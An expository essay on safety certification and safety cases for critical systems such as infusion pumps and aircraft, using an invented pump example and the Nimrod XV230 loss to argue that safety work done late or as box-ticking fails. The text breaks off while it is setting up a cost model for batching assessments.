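# Check-the-box safety certification and the case for continuous safety work during development

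## How safety certification works and what it asks of developers

Safety certification is a formal decision, by a regulator or an independent body, that a product meets the safety requirements for its use. Airliners, railway signalling systems and most medical devices that could seriously injure a patient need certification before they can enter service. The developer does most of the work. Its engineers look for ways the product could hurt someone, design and test safeguards, and submit the evidence for review by people outside the development team.

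European regulators used to rely mainly on prescriptive rules, such as construction codes, and an operator could claim that its plant was safe because it satisfied the rules. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) traces the move away from this approach to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Safety standards existed in both cases, but the designers and operators had not shown that they had considered safety systematically. Regulators responded by requiring developers and operators to argue for the safety of their own systems. The written standards and common practice differ on when developers should begin that argument and how often they should return to it.

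### From hazard to certificate

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a nuclear plant that releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard because the plant's engineers control it, whereas whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and the location of the nearest town, which they do not control. Under this definition, a broken part is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself.

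Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures that control them. It produces safety requirements, which are testable statements of what the system must do or must never do. Verification checks, by test, analysis or inspection, that the system meets those requirements. Validation separately checks that the requirements suit the people who will use the product. The developer gathers the results into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An assessor independent of the developers examines the evidence. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, requires the assessor to come from a different organisational unit than the people who wrote and tested the software. The regulator or certification body issues the certificate if it is satisfied with the evidence.

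In this invented example, whose figures are also invented, an infusion pump has a valve that can stick open. Infusion pumps feed a drug into a patient at a set rate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them in the United States. Its guidance for manufacturers preparing a submission, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), lists over-delivery among the hazards of such a system and broken valves among the causes of uncontrolled flow.

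| Step | Invented infusion pump |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The pump delivers more drug than the clinician ordered |
| Cause | The valve sticks open |
| Safety requirements | R1: the pump delivers at most 500 ml an hour. R2: the pump detects a stuck valve within 10 seconds and stops the flow. R3: the pump delivers no more than 2 ml after the fault |
| Verification | T1: testers measure the flow at the highest setting. T2: they jam the valve open and time the detection. T3: they collect and weigh the fluid that passes after the jam |
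| Claim | A stuck valve gives the patient no more than 2 ml of unwanted drug |

The claim holds. A flow of 500 ml an hour is 500 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.139 ml a second, so ten seconds of flow is about 1.4 ml, which is less than 2 ml.

However, the claim rests on two assumptions. The first is that the flow stops at the moment of detection. The patient would receive the full 2 ml after 14.4 seconds, which leaves the shut-off mechanism up to 4.4 seconds to act. The second is that a stuck valve never lets through more than 500 ml an hour. The FDA notes that a pump standing much higher than the infusion site can cause unintentional flow, so gravity could break this assumption. The safety case has to state such conditions because the tests support the claim only when they hold.

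The table's traceability is the set of recorded links between its rows. FDA recommends a traceability analysis to show that every hazardous situation has at least one control, and that the manufacturer has verified and validated every control in the final design. For each verification test, FDA asks for the requirement and why it matters, a description of the tested unit and how it relates to the finished device, the pass criteria, the method, the results, and the manufacturer's conclusions. The manufacturer therefore needs to justify using a result from an early prototype as evidence about the pump on sale.

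### The order of the work

Standards arrange these tasks in a safety life cycle, a sequence of phases from the first concept of a product to its disposal. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), commonly known as MIL-STD-882E, has one of the more compact versions. Under it, a programme documents its approach to safety, identifies the hazards, assesses the risk of each, identifies measures to reduce it, applies them, verifies the reduction, formally accepts the risk that remains, and manages risk for the rest of the system's life.

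The V-model is a common picture of the same order for development. The left arm of the V goes down from the user's needs through system requirements and architecture to the detailed design of each part. Engineers build the parts at the bottom. The right arm goes up through tests of single parts, combined parts and the whole system, with each level of testing checking the specification opposite it. In the invented pump, the 2 ml limit belongs near the top of the left arm. Lower down, the designers divide it into duties for a flow sensor, the software that reads the sensor and the shut-off mechanism. On the right arm, they test the software routine alone, then the routine with the sensor, and finally a complete pump with a jammed valve.

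The standards do not require developers to treat the V as a one-way schedule, though it is easy to read it that way. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, explicitly allows a team to return to a process it has already been through.

Civil aviation shows how closely safety analysis can follow design. Under ARP4761, its recommended practice for safety assessment, engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment while they are still writing the aircraft's requirements. They ask how each function, such as braking, could fail and classify the consequences. They carry out a preliminary system safety assessment as they choose the architecture, early enough to add a second, independent channel if a system needs one. During implementation, they use the final system safety assessment to check that the finished system meets its targets. For a failure that could destroy the aircraft, the target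 is a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

### Three ways to look for hazards

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start by listing each component and the ways it can fail, then work out what each failure does to the neighbouring parts and to the whole system. The pump's valve would get one row for sticking open, which gives too much drug, and another for sticking shut, which gives none. The method is thorough about single failures but much weaker on combinations. It also picks up failures that are a nuisance but not a danger, which slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, classify as unreliable but not unsafe.

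A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and joins its possible causes with AND gates (all must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). For the pump, an overdose of more than 2 ml might require that the valve sticks open AND that the monitor misses it. Suppose the valve sticks once in 10,000 hours of use and the monitor misses one stuck valve in 1,000. Multiplying the two figures gives one such overdose in ten million hours, but only if the failures are independent. A single power fault that disabled both the valve and the monitor would make the true rate far higher. Such calculated rates can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had predicted that a cell would vent once in ten million flight hours; in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

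STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a newer method that covers accidents that can happen without any component failing. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the system as a control structure, a diagram of who or what issues commands to what, and what feedback returns. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes operations management and human operators in the diagram alongside automated controllers and physical processes. Third, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to omit each command, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Fourth, they look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command. For the pump, one unsafe case is that the controller does not command a shut-off when the valve is stuck. This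 might happen if the controller receives the position it ordered for the valve instead of the valve's actual position. The patient would then get too much drug even though every component except the valve was working as specified.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost this way. According to Leveson and Thomas, the landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

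Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This claim needs independent support, because they are the method's leading proponents and the handbook gives no figures for the comparisons, only references to workshop presentations. Their narrower point, that an analysis confined to component failures will miss errors in the requirements, is hard to dispute. STPA can also begin before anyone has chosen the parts, as can aviation's functional hazard assessment, whereas an FMEA of components needs a list of components.

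### How a safety case sets out its argument

Kelly divides a safety case into requirements, evidence, and the argument that connects them. In his experience as a reviewer, developers most often neglect the argument. They supply hundreds of pages of fault trees and FMEA tables without explaining how these relate to the safety objectives.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. A goal is a claim about the system. A strategy states how the author intends to support the goal, usually by splitting it into smaller goals. The splitting continues until a goal is narrow enough to rest directly on a piece of evidence, which GSN calls a solution. Context boxes record the definitions and operating conditions on which a claim depends. For the invented pump, the top goal would be that the pump is acceptably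 safe for hospital use, with the permitted drugs and mounting height as context. The strategy would be to argue over each hazard in turn. For over-delivery, the goal would be that a stuck valve gives no more than 2 ml, and the reports of tests T1 to T3 would be the evidence. A reviewer who doubts the top claim can follow the lines down to find the step that fails to convince, though the diagram does not make that step any stronger.

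### Which standards apply, and who decides

The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. Which standard engineers follow is a separate question from which body approves the product.

| Industry | Main standards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial control and protection systems | IEC 61508 | Accredited certification bodies, such as TÜV SÜD or UL |
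| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, for electrical and electronic systems | In the EU, national type-approval authorities; in the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal rules |
| Civil aircraft | ARP4754 for system development, ARP4761 for safety assessment, DO-178C for software | The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe |
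| Medical devices | IEC 62304, for software | FDA in the United States; in the EU, independent "notified bodies" for all but the lowest-risk devices |

An approval can also rest on a comparison with an existing product. Most infusion pumps, for example, reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which FDA determines whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale.

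The work a standard requires depends on how bad a failure could be. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise every outcome of every decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. The standard grades effort because nobody can credibly estimate the probability of a design error in software the way engineers can estimate the wear of a valve. Certifying software therefore largely means judging how people developed it, and the assessor depends heavily on the developers' records.

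These standards already describe safety as work for the whole life of a product. IEC 61508 covers operation, modification and decommissioning. MIL-STD-882E defines system safety as applying "throughout all phases of the system life cycle" (quoted by Fairley, Pyster and Squires in *System Safety*). FDA advises pump manufacturers to develop the safety case in parallel with the device and to maintain it for as long as the pump is in use. British defence standards were firmer when Kelly described them. One required work to start at the earliest possible stage, while developers could still design hazards out. Another called for the software safety case to be formally issued three times, after the requirements, after the initial design and just before service.

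Late safety work therefore comes more from how developers work than from what the standards say, though the standards leave room for it. FDA's advice on timing is not legally binding. Where a regulator sees the documents only at submission, a file the team wrote in the last four months can look much like one it kept for four years, and a developer who writes the safety case at the end of development can still get the certificate.

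## What the check-the-box approach is and how it fails

A developer takes the check-the-box approach when its engineers do safety tasks mainly to obtain a certificate. They usually do the tasks once and late, so the results have little influence on the design. These features tend to occur together because a team that only wants the certificate has no reason to begin long before the submission or to return to the work afterwards. But they do not always occur together, so evidence that late work is harmful does not by itself show that the work was insincere.

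### Late work and hollow work

The makers of the invented infusion pump claim that a stuck valve gives the patient no more than 2 ml of unwanted drug. Suppose a safety engineer joins the project six weeks before the company submits the pump to the FDA. She jams the valve with the pump mounted well above the patient, and gravity raises the flow to 900 ml an hour instead of the 500 ml everyone had assumed. That is 0.25 ml a second, or 2.5 ml in the ten seconds the software takes to detect the fault, so the claim is false. The company postpones its submission and cuts the detection time to five seconds. The patient now receives 1.25 ml before detection, and the shut-off mechanism has three seconds to act before the total reaches 2 ml.

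The company did this analysis once, at the last moment, and it still made the pump safer. But a year earlier, the designers could have chosen a spring-loaded valve that closes whenever the power fails or the controller loses track of it. With six weeks left, they could only change the software, so the patient's safety depends on both a sensor and a program working.

Suppose another team writes its hazard analysis in the first month of the project by copying the one for the company's previous pump and changing the name. The old pump had a different type of valve, so the copied table has no row for a valve that sticks open. A manager signs the document, and the team puts a new date on it at every design review. This work is early and frequent enough that it would satisfy an auditor who checks dates, but it has no more effect on the pump than a document written the week before submission.

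The two teams differ in how they would have responded if the analysis had turned up a serious hazard. The work could control risk, however late it came, if the developer would have changed the design, restricted the pump's use or delayed the launch rather than just reworded the document. An outsider cannot observe this directly but can look for evidence either way, such as design changes that began with a safety finding, or hazards that stay open for months with nobody assigned to them.

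A pilot's checklist passes the test even though it is a list of boxes. The crew go through it before every flight, shortly before a mistake could kill them. They check, for example, that the wing flaps are in the right position, and move them if they aren't. Somebody has already worked out which steps are dangerous to omit, and the list helps a tired crew remember them. But a checklist is a poor substitute for hazard analysis, because it covers only the dangers its authors already knew about, and engineers do hazard analysis to find the others. Even a pilot's checklist stops protecting the crew if they call out "flaps set" without looking.

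In a 2019 paper, the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", the things an organisation does in the name of safety, such as risk assessments and audits, from the "safety of work", how well the organisation protects people from harm while it operates. An organisation can do more safety work without making its operations any safer. The check-the-box approach is the same problem in product development, where a team adds documents to the safety file without changing the product.

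Conversely, some systems with badly flawed safety arguments turn out to be acceptably safe in operation, as a contributor pointed out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. A hollow safety case therefore shows that the developer does not know whether the product is safe, not that the product is dangerous. Years without an accident can make it look as though the developer has proved the product safe.

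### Two views of when to write the safety case

Kelly contrasts two ways of fitting a safety case into a project. In what he calls the historical view, somebody writes the safety case only after engineers finish the design and the safety analyses. In the integrated view, the developer starts the safety case alongside the requirements and revises it as the design develops.

Kelly lists several problems with the historical view. The developer may discover at the end that no satisfactory argument is possible, and have to redesign or even scrap a finished product. Even without a redesign, the people who write the safety case have to argue for whatever design they receive. They may have to rely on an estimate that a failure is improbable, when an earlier change could have added a feature that prevents it. The reasons for safety-related design choices also get lost, because engineers record them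 best when they make the choices.

Kelly notes that few organisations publicise such failures, but he relays one account from BNFL, the British nuclear fuel company. The designers of its Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield worked more or less independently of the people responsible for the safety case. They sent a firm proposal to the safety department, which found hazards so significant that it could not make a convincing case. A second firm proposal, produced in the same way, had different but equally serious problems. BNFL reached an acceptable design only after it included the needs of the safety case in the design requirements.

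The safety work at Sellafield was late but sincere. The safety department read the proposals, objected, and twice sent the designers back at great expense. A department that only wanted a certificate would have found a way to argue for the first proposal. The case is therefore good evidence about the cost of doing safety work late, but not about insincere safety work.

The British defence standard that called for three versions of the software safety case follows the integrated view. The table lists what Kelly expects each version to contain, and the last column applies those expectations to the invented pump.

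| Version | When the developer issues it | What it contains | Invented pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After defining and reviewing the system requirements | The main hazards and safety requirements, the planned argument, and the kinds of evidence the developer expects to produce | Over-delivery is a hazard; the makers plan to show by test that a stuck valve gives no more than 2 ml |
| Interim | After the initial design and the first validation work | The argument, revised to fit the chosen design | The valve, sensor and shut-off mechanism, with the calculation that ten seconds of flow is about 1.4 ml |
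| Operational | Just before the system enters service | The full evidence about the system as built and tested | The results of tests T1 to T3 |

Kelly argues that a preliminary safety case is useful even though no detailed design exists yet to analyse or test. It gives the developer an early chance to agree with the regulator, at least informally, on what kind of argument would be acceptable. It also shows designers the safety objectives before they commit to a design. A reviewer of the pump's preliminary safety case could ask how high above the patient a nurse might hang the pump, and answering at that stage would take almost no work.

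The number of safety case versions varies. For Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the operator presented safety cases before first loading fuel, before first generating power and before exporting power to the national grid. Each time, the regulator could still refuse the next step. A team can still produce a hollow document at every stage, but repeated submissions give an attentive reviewer more chances to notice.

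In 2003, Kelly thought the integrated view was gaining ground. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that the historical view, which they also call "wrapping up", is still widespread in the car industry. They base this on their own experience, not on a survey, so their claim doesn't show how many manufacturers work this way. But they are well placed to judge, because most are at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and two work for the research arm of the truck maker TRATON and for MOIA, a mobility company.

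Loba and colleagues partly blame one-way readings of the V-model. They also cite Hobbs and others, who observed that developers could read ISO 26262 as calling for the safety argument to be finished just before deployment, although the standard allows teams to return to earlier steps. Some recent process diagrams for safety-critical systems still place the safety argument near the top of the V's right arm, where a project ends.

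According to Loba and colleagues, carmakers made the case for the safety of driver assistance systems by compiling the documents that the standards required. They argue that this is no longer enough for automated vehicles, which operate on open roads that nobody can fully specify in advance. Manufacturers of these vehicles need the explicit argument that, in Kelly's experience, developers most often neglect.

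Hobbs and his co-authors also describe how leaving the safety argument until late can weaken even honest work. A team that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around that evidence. If the pump's testers ran every test with the pump at the patient's level, a safety case written afterwards will cover only pumps at that level. The team can easily overlook the missing test because the file is already full of tests that passed.

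### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary.

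Haddon-Cave traced the fire to design flaws from three different decades. In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe for hot air from the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling system connected to that duct. In about 1989 British Aerospace made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel overflowing during refuelling most probably fed the fire. Together, these changes allowed fuel to touch pipes at about 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage. The crew could not reach that part of the aircraft, and it had no automatic fire suppression. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to accept the leaks as normal.

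The safety case was a chance to find all this. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when work on the Nimrod's was already under way. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

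BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left unresolved.

QinetiQ and the ministry's project team should have noticed the problems, but both signed the work off. QinetiQ's representatives had not read any of the BAE Systems reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and had not read the reports carefully. It then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave assigned primary responsibility for these failures to eight managers and engineers across the three organisations.

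In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the participants signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed. The engineers who dealt with the aircraft's leaks and hot pipes every week therefore had no say in how the document covered those dangers.

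One more warning came in November 2004, before the safety case was finished, when the hot-air duct of another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but the ministry's team completed the safety case four months later with H73 still classed as tolerable.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes the last flight. XV230 took on fuel from a tanker and turned towards its area of operations. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressurised hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar and began to descend. They last made radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards the pilot of an RAF Harrier above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

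Haddon-Cave attributed the state of the safety case to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Since people had already settled on that conclusion, the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. The people who compiled the hazard log had recorded and numbered the hazard that later killed the crew, but nobody treated an open entry as a reason to do something to the aircraft.

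The Nimrod is a clear example of superficial safety work. It is poor evidence against late safety work, although it is often cited for that. The aircraft had been in service for more than 30 years when the safety case began, so nobody could have written it early in development. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case, even at that stage, would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, which killed 14 people. That judgement is counterfactual but plausible, since the flaws were there to be found and the log already contained an entry for the duct.

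Haddon-Cave used the term "archaeology" for a temptation particular to old aircraft. Safety case writers dig out design documents from decades ago and show that the aircraft complied with them, without asking how age and wear have changed it since. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid told him that it was counterproductive to try to reconstruct the safety case that the developers should have written at the start. They recommended concentrating on current hazards and inadequate controls.

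Spending more does not fix this. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million, over seven times the cost of the first. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases in general gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and were too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. Secretaries at consultancy firms had typed up some of them, following a standard format.

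He also pointed out that little of this was new or specific to the armed forces. Lord Cullen heard similar complaints about the railways when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. Witnesses said that operators produced safety cases to comply with regulations and left much of the writing to outside experts. One former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

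Haddon-Cave linked the decline in the ministry's safety culture to budget cuts and reorganisation after 1998, but *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a website critical of the review, traces it to a policy from 1987. The dispute bears on who was to blame, but it does not affect his account of how the safety case was written and approved.

### Do safety cases invite this failure?

Nancy Leveson, whose work on STPA appeared in the previous section, thinks the problem is not limited to a few careless organisations. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds and to overlook evidence against it. A safety case begins with the claim that the system is safe. Someone whose job is to support that claim will look for supporting evidence and feel that the job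 is done once they find some.

Hawkins (2025) explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that waiting until the product is finished makes this worse, because finding it unsafe would then be expensive, which puts the people writing the safety case under pressure to show that it is safe. He treats confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises as separate weaknesses, but notes that a safety case written purely as paperwork is likely to have the other two as well.

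The bias can also arise without a deadline. On the Nimrod, 30 years of successful flights produced it. Nor does it require bad faith. An engineer who has to show that the pump stays within its 2 ml limit will naturally test it at a standard mounting height, while one who has to find a way to exceed the limit, and who may be just as honest and skilled, will try a taller pole.

Defenders of safety cases reply that Leveson is describing misuse. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that developers produce safety cases only at the end. Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when properly used. He wanted the ministry to keep them, write them in-house with the help of front-line staff, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

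They are right that a safety case doesn't have to be written late, as Kelly's three versions show. But if the "wrapping up" view is as common as Loba and colleagues believe, a regulator has to judge safety cases partly by how developers usually write them. The reply also doesn't address confirmation bias, which Habli and his co-authors accept is a credible criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, citing research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of it.

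A better reply is that other forms of certification have the same weakness. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of Leveson's paper of the same title, Wilkinson observes that prescriptive rules also imply that whoever follows them will be safe. A developer can tick off rules as thoughtlessly as it can fill in an argument. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer reported that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to assessors who work with safety cases, and that he saw no systematic bias among those assessors. This is one person's impression, and it concerns the people who review safety cases, whereas Leveson's argument is mainly about the people who write them.

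Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. He is right that a claim this strong needs a source, but his data cannot settle the question. Britain introduced offshore safety cases in the early 1990s, and the series he cites starts in the late 1990s, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Major accidents are also so rare that there is little good evidence either way. The argument about bias does not depend on the accident-rate claim, which should be set aside.

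Nobody in this debate is neutral. Wilkinson spent ten years regulating offshore oil for the British government and helped develop its safety case regime. Hawkins works at the University of York, where GSN was developed, and Leveson is a leading advocate of STPA. Despite their different commitments, all three agree that somebody has to look for reasons why the system might be unsafe.

Wilkinson and Hawkins differ on who should challenge a safety argument. Wilkinson relies on the regulator, and says that Leveson gives too little attention to the rigorous challenge that British and Australian offshore regulators provide. Hawkins wants the people who write a safety argument to challenge it themselves each time they add a layer. He distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that a claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim.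 For the pump, a hospital's report of a 3 ml overdose from a stuck valve would rebut the 2 ml claim. Discovering that the testers never raised the pump above the patient would undercut the claim, because the tests would no longer be a good reason to believe it, though it might still be true.

Either kind of challenge could have exposed H73. But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose staff signed it without reading the reports, so the review became another box to check. An outside reviewer corrects the authors' bias only if the reviewer reads the reports and has the standing to refuse to sign.

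## Why safety tasks are done once and late

BNFL's safety department took its job seriously, yet it saw each proposal for the Alpha Reduction Plant only after the designers had settled on it. Nobody has to intend this pattern, because ordinary features of engineering projects make waiting look better, at least to the person who decides. Hazard analysis takes many hours from people who are hard to find, and its results become obsolete when the design changes. Safety staff often work with different tools and budgets from the software developers. An outside assessment can cost nearly as much for a small change as for a large one.

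### Hours of specialist work

*Safety Case Development*, a 1990s paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, works through the analysis of an experimental computer-aided braking system for a car. The system is small, with six software processes and eleven data flows. The analysts use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they take each flow in turn and ask what would happen if it deviated from the design. A value could be missing, unwanted, early, late, wrong in a way the system can detect, or wrong in a way it cannot. Checking eleven flows for six deviations each means answering 66 questions.

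At an illustrative ten minutes each, the 66 questions would take 11 hours of meetings, or 55 working hours for a group of five. The York group's software could generate the questions from a model of the design, but people still had to answer them. The answers only identify the hazards. In the example there are seven, including locked wheels and a complete loss of braking, and the plan then requires a fault tree for each one.

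*Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) describes producing fault trees and FMEAs in industrial projects as slow manual work that becomes very hard or even unfeasible for an entire complex system. Developers who work in short iterations need these analyses throughout the design, so they have to repeat this work.

Few people can do safety work well. Wilson and colleagues observe that a project usually has a few key people who know the system and its safety in depth, and that much of what they know never reaches the safety case. If a company has one such engineer and four products in development, it will probably send her to whichever product is closest to submission. She is busy all year, but every team meets her late, as the makers of the invented pump did.

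The method can also take too much work. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), one participant had tried a new hazard analysis method at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found it too complicated for the team's timeline. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) responds to the same objection to using STPA on the most capable general-purpose AI models by saying that analysts can concentrate on the losses that worry them most. That would save time in the later steps, but the analysts would still have to draw a detailed control structure first, and a team that expects to redesign the system next month has little reason to start.

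### Rework when the design moves

Another participant in the 2022 interviews said that a team cannot always complete its safety analysis up front, because the technology's capabilities are still developing. A new review has to begin as soon as the last one ends.

Some of this rework is unavoidable, but poor records add a lot more. According to Wilson and colleagues, developers normally write the safety case as one long document that summarises results from many others, and they have to check the links between these documents by hand. Analysts often leave out the formula or assumptions behind a calculated figure, so somebody has to reconstruct them when the input data change. The main difficulty is knowing which parts of the safety case a change affects, and engineers who can't tell tend to redo more than they need to.

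The effect on timing can be large. Suppose the pump's hazard analysis takes 120 hours, the design changes once a month for a year, and each change affects a twentieth of the analysis.

| Approach | Hours over the year |
|---|---|
| Start early and update only the affected parts | 120 + 12 × 6 = 192 |
| Start early and redo everything after each change | 120 + 12 × 120 = 1,560 |
| Wait until the design stops changing | 120 |

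A team that knows what each change affects saves only 72 hours by waiting, and a year of early warnings is worth that extra work. A team that doesn't know saves 1,440 hours, so its manager will find it hard to justify starting early.

Change impact analysis means working out which hazards, requirements, tests and safety claims a change affects. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, summarise two studies of how engineers do it. Borg and others interviewed 14 practitioners, who felt overwhelmed by the information they had to process and had trouble trusting and updating earlier analyses. De la Vara and others surveyed 97 practitioners and found that their tools gave them too little help.

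### Separate tools and separate teams

Software developers usually keep code, tests and configuration in a shared repository, where each change triggers an automatic build and a set of tests. In *Safety Factories*, Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) argue that safety engineers rarely have anything similar. The engineers' tools store hazard tables, fault trees and safety arguments in separate databases and file formats, so specialists have to compare them with each other and with the software by hand. The tools also track versions differently, which makes it hard to tell which analysis belongs to which release.

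Suppose a programmer lengthens the infusion pump's fault detection time from 10 seconds to 12 because nurses complain about false alarms. She updates the test, and the build passes. The hazard table, in a spreadsheet on another department's drive, still lists 10 seconds. At 500 ml an hour, the patient now receives about 1.7 ml before detection, which leaves the shut-off mechanism 2.4 seconds to act before the total exceeds the claimed maximum of 2 ml, instead of 4.4. The claim might still hold, but nobody has checked whether the mechanism is fast enough. Somebody will probably notice the mismatch when assembling the file for the FDA.

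Teams are split in the same way as their tools. Cârlan and colleagues describe poor communication among safety, system and software engineers, and documents that exist "just" to satisfy process and legal requirements. *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (2023) describes a disconnect between safety analysis and software development, and cites safety experts who complained of poor tools and unclear guidance.

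*Safety Factories* is a two-page manifesto based on its authors' experience, and it doesn't measure how common the problem is. It proposes building safety checks into the software pipeline, and Wagner's employer, Edge Case, is developing a product on these principles. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey of a related problem provides some independent support. In it, 72% of respondents who had an opinion agreed that safety and security specialists rarely interact while a project is setting its requirements.

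### Budgets and launch dates

An early safety decision often costs one department money and saves money for another. Suppose an early analysis and a spring-loaded valve would add $60,000 to the pump's development budget and save the service department $200,000 in repairs and replacements. The company would gain $140,000, but the development manager's performance review depends on the development budget, which includes only the $60,000 cost. Neither budget includes the benefit to patients who would avoid an overdose. Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey cannot test this argument from incentives because they did not ask which department pays.

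Launch dates can also delay safety work. The whole company knows when the submission to the regulator is due, but a preliminary hazard analysis may have no deadline that anyone outside the safety team would notice. When the project falls behind, managers can postpone the analysis without moving the launch. One of Gleirscher and Nyokabi's respondents complained that safety work "always gets delayed" and that safety staff are the last to receive the information they need.

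More deadlines can therefore help. Wilson and colleagues noted that some industries were moving towards phased submissions like those for Sizewell B, either to a regulator or within the company.

### What an outside assessment costs

According to Cârlan and colleagues, more strongly regulated industries, such as railways and aerospace, require an independent assessment before every software release. If each assessment is expensive, the developer has a reason to release less often and put more changes into each release.

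In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA charged $26,067 for a standard 510(k) submission, the usual route for infusion pumps, and $579,272 for an original premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. It typically charged $86,891 to review a significant design change to a device that already had premarket approval. Small businesses pay less. The manufacturer's own tests and documents cost extra.

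A 2010 survey of more than 200 medical technology companies, by medical device entrepreneur and investor Josh Makower and his co-authors, produced a much larger figure. The companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) product from concept to clearance, including $24 million on activities that depended on or related to the FDA. Industry associations supported the survey, and the costs were self-reported. The $24 million overstates the cost of certification because it includes work that a careful manufacturer would have done without a regulator.

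The reported costs of the two Nimrod safety cases fall between these figures. The amounts vary so much because they measure different things. A developer deciding how often to seek an assessment needs to know the cost of one more, including the staff time to prepare for it, and none of these figures isolates that cost.

### Why a high fixed cost leads to batching

A simple model illustrates how much the cost of an assessment could matter. Suppose a developer seeks an assessment every T months, and each one costs F dollars regardless of how many changes it covers. Each month r changes arrive, and each finished change costs the developer h dollars in lost sales or delayed improvements for every month it waits for approval.

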